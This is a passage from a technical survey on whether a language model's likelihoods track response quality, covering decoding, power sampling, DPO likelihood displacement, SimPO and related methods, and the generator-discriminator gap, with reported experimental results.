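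Length normalisation recovered most of the lost translation quality. On the subset of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could test it, it raised the exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4, though the approximate search without normalisation still scored slightly higher, at 37.0. They concluded that normalisation fixes the length of translations but not the underlying fault in the model.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the search for the single most likely translation. The most likely translations together have so little probability that which one ranks first is essentially arbitrary, but the distribution as a whole reproduces many statistics of real translations.

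In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in open-ended writing. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences with a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. Given the start of a news story about an American football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that soon went back to copying the prompt had a log-likelihood of −14. Their examples are of similar length, so brevity doesn't explain the difference. But fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were above the turning point.

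Later work showed that even a perfect model's most probable response can be bad. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in which a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data consists of ten bad texts instead. Each bad text has probability $\epsilon/10$ and each good one $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$, so the bad texts are more probable once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a model that has learned the data perfectly ranks each bad text above every good one, though it generates a bad text only about once in a trillion samples.

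Their experiments support this account. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts in the base model LLaMA 7B, but for only 16% and 7.7% in two versions tuned to follow instructions. When the base model's top response wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer, so the probability was divided among few good responses. In a translation model and a story model, the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length allowed a full sentence, though they could search only up to 12 tokens.

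The older result is therefore weaker evidence against likelihood as a measure of quality than it once seemed. It concerns a few extreme texts that models seldom produce, so we can infer little from it about how likelihood ranks two ordinary responses.

### Evidence that likelihood tracks quality

Likelihood carries information about quality. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 50 responses per question from models including Phi-3.5 Mini and Mistral 7B, on tasks such as mathematics, logic and science. Correct responses tended to have higher likelihoods than incorrect ones for every model and task they examined. Picking the most probable sample always beat picking one at random, and most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. It didn't always beat the usual method of taking the most likely token at each step, and drawing more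 samples sometimes made the results worse. One cause was that the most probable response could be too short to include the necessary working.

Huang and colleagues call any process that shifts a model toward responses it is already more certain of sharpening. The RLHF objective shows what it does. If the reward is a response's log-likelihood under the reference model, the optimal model becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

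Sharpening raises every likelihood to a power and rescales. It adds no information and never changes the likelihood ordering, but it makes the most likely responses far more common in the output. If one response was twice as likely as another, a power of 4 makes it 16 times as likely.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from this sharpened distribution without any training. Lowering the temperature gives a different distribution, because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a first token A leads to two responses with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and B leads to two with 0.25 each. A and B are equally likely at any temperature above zero, but after squaring the four responses' likelihoods, A's two responses have 58% of the total. To sample from the sharpened distribution, Karan and Du start with a draft, rewrite it from a random point onward, and keep or reject the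 new version according to the two versions' likelihoods. Repeating this many times generates roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

They compared the results with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were:

| | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
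| HumanEval (code) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the improvement on the first three tests came from low temperature alone. The best power was about 4, and Karan and Du note that maximising likelihood isn't necessarily best for reasoning. The gain on general requests, the task most like ordinary preference data, was small in absolute terms, and for another model, Phi-3.5 Mini, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues sampled from essentially the same kind of distribution, excluding the region of the likelihood trap, and found that it did poorly on open-ended text from GPT-2. The method seems to work best on tasks where answers are either right or wrong.

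Later results on power sampling are mixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the original method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, and found little difference in accuracy from taking the most likely token at each step. Power sampling scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3%, and 10.0% on older problems, compared with 11.1%. Responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and those ending in repetition nearly doubled, to 13.1%. The likelihood trap evidently still exists in recent models.

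### Training on a model's own confidence

If likely responses are often correct, a model might improve by training on its own confidence, without labels. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five confidence-based rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Math accuracy rose at first, in some cases as fast as with correct labels, and then fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

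How it collapsed depended on the reward. Rewarding the plain likelihood made responses too short, and rewarding the average log-likelihood filled them with repetition. These are the biases that summing and averaging token log-probabilities suggest, and training exaggerates them. Averaging doesn't always prevent short responses, though. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), confidence rewards cut responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, and also increased repetition. By comparison, GRPO kept responses at about 5,300 tokens.

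He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured, right or wrong. The signal is therefore useful to the extent that the model is already more confident in correct answers. On small datasets, the same rewards could help without causing a collapse.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) similarly concludes that training a model on its own output over several rounds changes its confidence far more than its knowledge. Even its confidence need not change, because the expected update is zero when the samples come exactly from the model's own distribution. In a test with a single training run, selecting the samples by the model's own confidence made it more overconfident.

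### Whether the signal depends on who wrote the responses

Huang and colleagues, like Karan and Du, compare responses that one model wrote to the same prompt. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states the underlying assumption that, among possible continuations of a fixed prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often. Because such responses come from the same model and often have a similar style and length, much of what distorts the likelihood of off-policy pairs cancels out.

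However, a model's likelihoods can track quality even when the model didn't write the responses. GPT-3 didn't write the options in the multiple-choice tests and still chose well by likelihood on several of them. The models that Li tested ordered code pairs well when the two versions differed by only a token or two. Likelihood seems to track quality only when the responses are otherwise alike, and a model's own samples are the most common source of such responses. None of these studies tests this directly by having the same raters compare on-policy and off-policy pairs for the same prompts.

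The relationship between likelihood and quality can reverse between individual responses and averages over many responses. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) generated 50,000 responses from a version of Llama 2 7B tuned with RLHF, using 25 sampling settings. They measured each response's reward model score and its likelihood under the model before tuning. For individual responses the rank correlation was +0.38, so likelier responses tended to get somewhat higher reward scores. For averages over large collections of responses the correlation was −0.93.

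Tan and colleagues' explanation starts from the optimal RLHF model, whose log-likelihood for a response equals the reference model's log-likelihood plus the reward term $r/\beta$ and a constant. Large collections sampled from the optimal model all have nearly the same average log-likelihood under it, so a collection with a higher average log-likelihood under the reference model must have a lower average reward. In the experiment, higher temperatures gave less probable collections with higher rewards. The correlation of −0.93 is less precise than the number of collections suggests, because they were all resampled from the output of the same 25 settings. But it does show that a positive relationship among single responses doesn't justify ranking models or sampling settings by average likelihood.

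### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the final response. Call the reasoning $c$ and the final response $a$. The likelihood of the final response is then a sum over every reasoning text the model could have written:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{c} \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c).$$

If a model reasons before it responds, scoring the response directly after the prompt measures how likely the response is without that reasoning. Suppose that without reasoning a model gives the right answer to a hard problem a probability of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.30. When it reasons, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 after 90% of its reasoning texts and 0.01 after the rest. The right answer's true likelihood, averaged over these texts, is about 0.89, so scoring without reasoning ranks the two answers in the wrong order. This scoring also relies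 on the model's predictions without reasoning, a situation that may have been rare in its training.

A short answer's total probability is easy to estimate by letting the model reason many times and counting how often each answer appears. Huang and colleagues used this count as an alternative to likelihood, and it generally improved accuracy more. The count covers different lines of reasoning and also combines all the wordings that lead to the same answer, so the answer's probability is no longer split among them.

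The estimate becomes unreliable for full-length responses. Suppose a response has a log-likelihood of −200 after typical reasoning, but −150 after reasoning that plans that exact response, and the model writes such reasoning once in a million attempts. The rare reasoning contributes about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as much to the sum as all the typical reasoning, yet a thousand samples would almost certainly miss it. We then can't say with any confidence which of two off-policy responses is more likely under such a model.

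Access is a further obstacle. Anyone can compute likelihoods for a model with downloadable weights, but for other models researchers depend on what the provider returns. In 2024, Huang and colleagues could still get log-likelihoods for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from OpenAI. As of 2025, OpenAI returned token probabilities for its chat models when they answered without reasoning, Google returned them for some Gemini models, and Anthropic didn't return them for Claude. These policies may have changed since. The available probabilities generally covered only text the model had just generated, so researchers couldn't use them to score the two given responses in a preference pair.

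## Does a better ordering produce better responses?

Ranking accuracy and win rate usually improve together early in preference training. Later, training can keep improving the likelihood ordering while the model's own answers get worse. This can happen because a loss that compares two given responses hardly restricts the probabilities of all the others.

### Both measures during training

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. At successive stages, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the reference model's. Both measures rose at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so this isn't ordinary overfitting.

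In a second experiment they varied the influence of the reference model. With $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ again standing for the two models' log-ratios, the modified loss multiplies the reference term by a number $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \gamma\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives DPO, and setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss. The table shows the effect of $\gamma$ on a pair where the reference model assigns the dispreferred response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the preferred one, with $\beta = 0.1$.

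| $\gamma$ | Loss at the start | Loss needed for a correct order | Initial update factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

Training gives misordered pairs a lot of weight when $\gamma$ is low, but as $\gamma$ rises, most of the weight shifts to pairs that are already in the right order. Chen and colleagues trained models at nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher. Among models that had moved far from the reference model, those with higher ranking accuracy tended to have lower win rates.

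To explain this, they speculate that a model acquires most of its writing ability during pre-training, and that pushing the two likelihoods too far apart damages that ability. This fits an earlier result from Liu and colleagues, in which Tülu 2 7B reached its highest DPO ranking accuracy at the setting where its output degenerated.

The agreement between ranking accuracy and win rate early in training is limited evidence that a better ordering produces better responses, because two quantities that both improve as training begins will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The evidence also comes from one small model and one dataset, and with 500 answers, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four points. The later divergence is more informative because it shows that ranking accuracy can rise without the win rate rising.

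### How both responses can lose probability

DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred response gains on the dispreferred one, even if both become less probable. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. Raters preferred "No" to "Never", and nobody compared either with "Yes". Training could end in either of these ways:

| Answer | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
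| No (preferred) | 0.300 | 0.519 | 0.238 |
| Never (dispreferred) | 0.600 | 0.381 | 0.175 |
| Yes (not compared) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.587 |

In both outcomes the preferred answer has gained 1 nat relative to the other, so at $\beta = 1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. Both outcomes also correct the order, so the ranking accuracy on this pair rises from 0 to 100%. But the model gives the dangerous answer 10% of the time in outcome A and 59% of the time in outcome B.

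DPO's loss can't distinguish the two outcomes because it determines only a ratio of likelihoods, a problem sometimes called likelihood underdetermination. RLHF would distinguish them because its reward model also scores "Yes" and its penalty for moving away from the reference model covers everything the model generates. DPO's loss includes the reference model's likelihoods for only the two compared responses.

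*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses while the loss improves. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, interference between training examples or tokens, or earlier instruction tuning. Razin and colleagues tested a case in which most of these causes are absent. They used DPO to train each model on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Both the preferred and the rejected response were single tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

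| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
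| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, most of the probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. The same happened in models without the instruction tuning and when IPO replaced DPO.

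### Why the opposite answer can gain

A language model stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$ and scores the token by the inner product of this vector with the hidden state, the model's representation of the text so far. Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. For any third token, Razin and colleagues show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \big\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

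up to a term that is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point along the difference between the two answers, which may be quite unlike the preferred answer itself.

In the bleach example, suppose each vector is a single number measuring how affirmative the answer is, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" makes its hidden state more affirmative. A step of size 1 changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2, which multiplies their weights by 2.7, 0.37 and 0.14. Rescaling the weights so that the probabilities sum to one gives outcome B.

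Longer responses add a dependence on the hidden states along the way. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, of a pair as

$$\langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation treats the hidden states as parameters that training can adjust directly, which simplifies how a real network learns, so the researchers also tested the score in practice. They chose sets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score and trained a separate model on each set. The likelihood of the preferred responses rose when the model was trained on low-scoring pairs, but fell further as the score increased. Two simpler measures of similarity,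 one of which was the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict these changes.

Length also affects the score. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response is often the longer one. For Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the first part of the score.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

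Displacement can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

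After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The models were trained only to refuse, so a competing goal of being helpful can't explain the drops.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. As in the "No" and "Never" example, the model learned to distinguish one refusal from another, and probability shifted from refusals to compliant responses. Training separately on pairs in which neither response was a refusal also lowered the refusal rate.

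Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores solved the problem and made the models refuse more than before. Adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred response's likelihood also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Training on human-labeled pairs from various other models caused no displacement either.

Those last pairs were off-policy, while the harmful pairs came from the model being trained. Chen et al., among others, recommend on-policy data because it keeps the comparisons close to what the model writes. But a model's own samples tend to resemble one another, and training on near-duplicates can cause displacement.

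Models tuned with DPO usually follow instructions better, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in such training. Still, displacement offers a more specific explanation for the falling win rate in the Pythia experiment than a general loss of ability. Chen and colleagues note that if the likelihoods of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fall, the probability must go to other, possibly undesirable, text, but they didn't trace where it went.

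### Keeping the preferred response probable

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent displacement by changing the loss. They point out that some preference pairs in UltraFeedback contain two almost identical responses. In one pair, both are the single word "Female."

Their method multiplies the dispreferred response's term by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w - f\,\beta\log\rho_l\big).$$

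As before, $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the factors by which training has changed the two likelihoods. Suppose both log-likelihoods fall by 10 nats. In DPO the two changes cancel, so the loss stays the same. With $f = 0.75$, the preferred response's fall still counts as 10 nats, but the other response's fall counts as only 7.5, so the loss rises.

The drawback is that the method pushes the two responses apart less strongly. Yang and colleagues compared one training step of their method with one of DPO, starting from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. They calculated that the preferred response would be more probable than under DPO on 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and that the gap between the implicit rewards would be smaller on 81.7%. The calculation covers only the first step, but full training runs showed the same trade-off.

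They recommend an $f$ close to 1, which lowers reward accuracy only slightly. With suitable settings, the tuned models beat DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, and in direct comparisons of responses. So a model can give better responses even when its implicit reward is slightly less accurate.

### Training the likelihood ordering directly

If a correct likelihood ordering were enough to produce good responses, methods that train it directly should beat DPO. RRHF and SLiC are two of them. RRHF penalises the model when the dispreferred response has the higher average log-likelihood, and the penalty disappears once the order is correct. SLiC uses plain log-likelihoods and keeps pushing until the preferred response leads by a fixed amount $\delta$:

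$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

Both add a term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response. Neither compares the likelihoods with a reference model's.

SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, also works without a reference model. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - m\right),$$

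where $m$ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Typical settings are $\beta = 2$ and $m = 1$. To meet that margin, the preferred response needs an average log-likelihood 0.5 nats per token above the other's, for example token probabilities of 0.80 against 0.49.

Meng and colleagues trained all four methods on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers. In the "instruct" columns, the starting model wrote the responses in the training pairs.

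| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SLiC | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| SimPO with no margin | 16.8% | 30.9% | – | – |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% | – | – |

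SimPO beats DPO in every column, but RRHF and SLiC do worse than DPO in every column, so targeting the likelihood ordering doesn't by itself determine response quality. The comparison is limited because the methods differ in several ways at once, and a method that targets the ordering may not improve it. The results also depend on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, RRHF and SLiC did slightly better than DPO when training started from the instruct version of Mistral.

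The last row is the most direct test of plain ranking accuracy. Without length normalisation, SimPO trains the model to give the preferred response the higher sequence likelihood, by a margin. The resulting model does worse than one trained with DPO and, for the instruct version of Mistral, only two points better than one with no preference tuning.

Meng and colleagues attribute the failure to response length. When the preferred response is longer, the model has to raise the probability of long text to rank it first. The trained model wrote long, repetitive answers. Its average log-likelihoods had a rank correlation of 0.82 with response length, compared with 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. Preferred responses that were shorter than the rejected ones still had lower average log-likelihoods.

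Varying the margin is a cleaner experiment because only one number changes. Meng and colleagues trained SimPO models with increasing margins and measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs, which for SimPO is the same as length-normalised ranking accuracy. This accuracy kept rising with the margin, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average likelihood of the preferred responses, as one would expect from displacement. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated.

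This repeats the pattern from Pythia with a different method, a larger model and other data. SimPO's win rate also falls, even though SimPO has no mismatch between its implicit reward and the likelihood, so that mismatch can't be the whole explanation for DPO.

### The opening of a response

The first few tokens determine what kind of response a model gives, but they contribute little to the likelihood of a long response. Suppose a model gets an unsafe request. It starts with "I" with probability 0.05, which leads to a refusal, and with "Sure" with probability 0.95, which leads to compliance. One particular refusal continues for 100 tokens that each have probability 0.99, and one particular compliant response continues for 100 tokens that each have probability 0.90. The log-likelihoods are −4.0 for the refusal and −10.6 for the compliant response. This refusal is therefore about 700 times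 as likely as this compliant response, and length normalisation doesn't change the order. The model still complies 95% of the time, because that probability is spread over a great many compliant responses.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that this neglect of early tokens helps explain why a better reward often fails to produce better text. To test how early in a response its quality is determined, they cut pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had models complete the openings, and scored the results with a reward model. Even when the openings were short, completions of the preferred response scored higher. The difference grew with longer openings and then levelled off.

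The proposed remedy, POET, shortens the longer response in every pair to the length of the shorter one before training. Comparing these equal-length openings provably leads to the same optimal model as comparing whole responses, but the proof requires knowing the value of each opening's best continuation. Nobody can compute that value, so POET reuses the original labels. In checks with a reward model, the original preference still held after shortening in 91 to 98% of pairs.

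With POET, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.9% to 24.7% on the base version of Mistral 7B, and SimPO's rose from 20.0% to 24.2%. In a separate test on harmful requests, the share of safe responses from the DPO model rose from 45.2% to 82.1%. One would expect early tokens to matter most on such requests, because refusals and compliant answers usually differ from the first words.

The results for DPO on general requests may be due more to the length of responses than to their openings. Xiao and colleagues also tested SamPO, which removes the effect of length by calculating rewards from a random subset of tokens, and D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight.

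| Added to the basic method | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| SamPO (equalises length) | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| D²PO (stresses early tokens) | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| POET | 24.7% | 24.2% |

For DPO, equalising length alone gives about four fifths of POET's improvement, and stressing early tokens gives little. SimPO already corrects for length, so its smaller gain from POET plausibly comes from stressing early tokens instead.

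POET can also hurt performance. It lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points on the dataset where 93.8% of labels still held after responses were truncated. Xiao and colleagues warn against using it for tasks such as mathematics, where whether an answer is right may depend on the last token.

### Comparing methods on both measures

Deng and colleagues developed AMaPO to improve ranking accuracy, expecting this to produce better responses. It replaces SimPO's fixed margin with one that depends on the pair. The margin is zero if the preferred response leads by more than the average in the current batch of training pairs. Otherwise, the margin grows exponentially with the shortfall, so training concentrates on the worst-ordered pairs.

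The table gives the accuracy on RM-Bench and then the length-controlled win rate. α-DPO is another variant with an adaptive margin.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 55.8 / 15.1 | 56.5 / 21.5 | 58.4 / 17.2 | 58.1 / 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 54.6 / 18.2 | 56.9 / 22.0 | 58.2 / 21.7 | 58.6 / 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 53.2 / 26.8 | 54.9 / 32.1 | 55.2 / 34.2 | 55.5 / 34.5 |
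| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 53.4 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 44.7 | 55.0 / 46.6 | 56.5 / 46.1 |

Within each row, the methods rank in roughly the same order on both measures. DPO is always last on both, and AMaPO is first or second. But on the base version of Mistral, α-DPO orders pairs most accurately, while its win rate is seven points lower than AMaPO's. On the instruct version of Llama, α-DPO orders pairs less accurately than SimPO but has a higher win rate.

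The relationship reverses when the same method is applied to different starting models. DPO has a higher ranking accuracy on the base version of Mistral than on the instruct version of Llama (55.8% against 53.4%), but a lower win rate (15.1% against 40.3%). Ranking accuracy may help to choose between methods applied to one starting model, but it is a poor guide to which of two different models writes better.

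It is unclear whether all these accuracies measure likelihood orderings. The win rates for DPO and SimPO also match those of Meng and colleagues to the last decimal, so the accuracy and win rate in a cell may come from different training runs.

Deng and colleagues also varied $\beta$ for AMaPO on the base version of Llama. As $\beta$ increased, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose until around $\beta = 3$, then fell. Unlike in the SimPO experiment, overly strong training harmed the ordering as well as the win rate.

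The newest comparison, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, trains models on lists of five ranked responses. Its losses differ from DPO's in a way that bears on displacement. With only two responses, whose implicit rewards are $r_w$ and $r_l$, the two main variants are

$$e^{-r_w} + r_l \quad\text{(reverse KL)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\big(\sigma(r_l) - \sigma(r_w)\big)\quad\text{(total variation)}.$$

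DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards, so it doesn't change when both rewards fall by the same amount. The reverse-KL and total-variation losses do change. If the difference is 1, the reverse-KL loss is lowest when the preferred response has a reward of 0, and the total-variation loss is lowest when the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. Both losses are higher when the two rewards fall far below these values.

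The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Ranking accuracy is length-normalised, and the win rate is against the same model before training. PL-DPO and Mallows-RCPO are existing methods for ranked lists.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6% | – |
| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9% | 58.8% |
| PL-DPO | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| Total variation | 55.4% | 81.2% |
| Reverse KL | 56.6% | 70.1% |

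The two new variants are ahead on both measures, but reverse KL orders the pairs slightly better than total variation, while its win rate is 11 points lower. With 805 prompts, that difference is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. Total variation also won more often when the researchers started from either of two Llama models, but reverse KL won more often when they started from Gemma 2B.

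The win rates are high partly because the comparison was with the starting models, which had no instruction tuning and so had not learned to answer requests. The target order also depends heavily on which model produced each response. Five model configurations produced the lists, and before the researchers filtered the data, the smallest model's response came last for about 80% of prompts. A model can improve its ordering on such data by making patterns typical of the smallest model less probable, and its own answers may improve for the same reason. Ordering accuracy and win rate would then rise together without the better ordering causing the better answers.

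## Judging versus generating: the generator-discriminator gap

A model's stated judgements about which of two responses is better, or whether a response is right, can be better or worse than the responses it generates. Researchers call this difference the generator-discriminator gap, a name that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) credit to Alex Gray in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Other papers use the terms generator-validator gap or generation-verification gap. Researchers use these names for three different things.

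### Three meanings of the gap

Some tasks, such as 3-SAT puzzles, are easier to check than to solve. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and a solution sets every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, but finding one can mean searching through about 10¹⁵ possible settings for just 50 variables. This difference is a property of the puzzle and holds for any solver. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can build a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one. The gap is therefore the extra work of searching, and whether a solver can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question. For a poem or an essay, the only checker is an approximate judgement of quality, so using it to choose among candidates raises the expected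 quality but doesn't guarantee a good result. Checking also isn't always easier than solving. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where checking the plan may raise economic questions as hard as the original problem.

A model can also be better at judging than at generating. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted a right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. These figures exaggerate the gap, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. If the model knew some scores and guessed the rest, an average of 84% on the yes-or-no questions would mean that it knew 68% of them, still well above the 50% it generated correctly.

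A model can contradict itself. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Checking the sum is no easier than doing it, and one can spot the contradiction without knowing the right answer.

A model can be equally accurate at generating and judging answers and still contradict itself. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then judges 80 of its 100 answers correctly. If its 20 misjudgements all concern wrong answers, it accepts all 100 answers and never contradicts itself. If they all concern right answers, it rejects 40 answers, 20 of them right and 20 wrong. In half of those contradictions, the model has caught its own mistake, which is often the reason for asking it to check.

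### How the idea developed

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI wanted models to help people find flaws in text. They trained each model jointly to answer questions (mostly by summarising one aspect of a passage), to judge whether an answer has flaws, and to write critiques that point out the flaws. With this joint training, a model that could detect a mistake in one task could in principle use that knowledge in the others.

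The researchers put the three skills on one scale by measuring how much each could improve the model's answers. The model wrote two answers to a question. To test discrimination, the researchers kept the answer the model considered less likely to be flawed. To test critique, they kept the answer whose model-written critique people found less severe. They then compared the chosen answer with a single sample. A perfect choice has a win rate of 75%, because half the time the chosen answer is the sample itself, which counts as half a win.

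Choosing an answer by verdict or by critique beat not choosing on nearly every task, except where the models couldn't do the task at all. This is a modest result, because the gap on this scale is positive whenever a model's verdicts contain any information about which of its two answers is better. On summaries and 3-SAT, the models' verdicts selected better answers than their critiques did, while on addition and a reading-comprehension test the critiques did better. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. For summaries, they also suggest that a model might instead recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's answers tend to have flaws.

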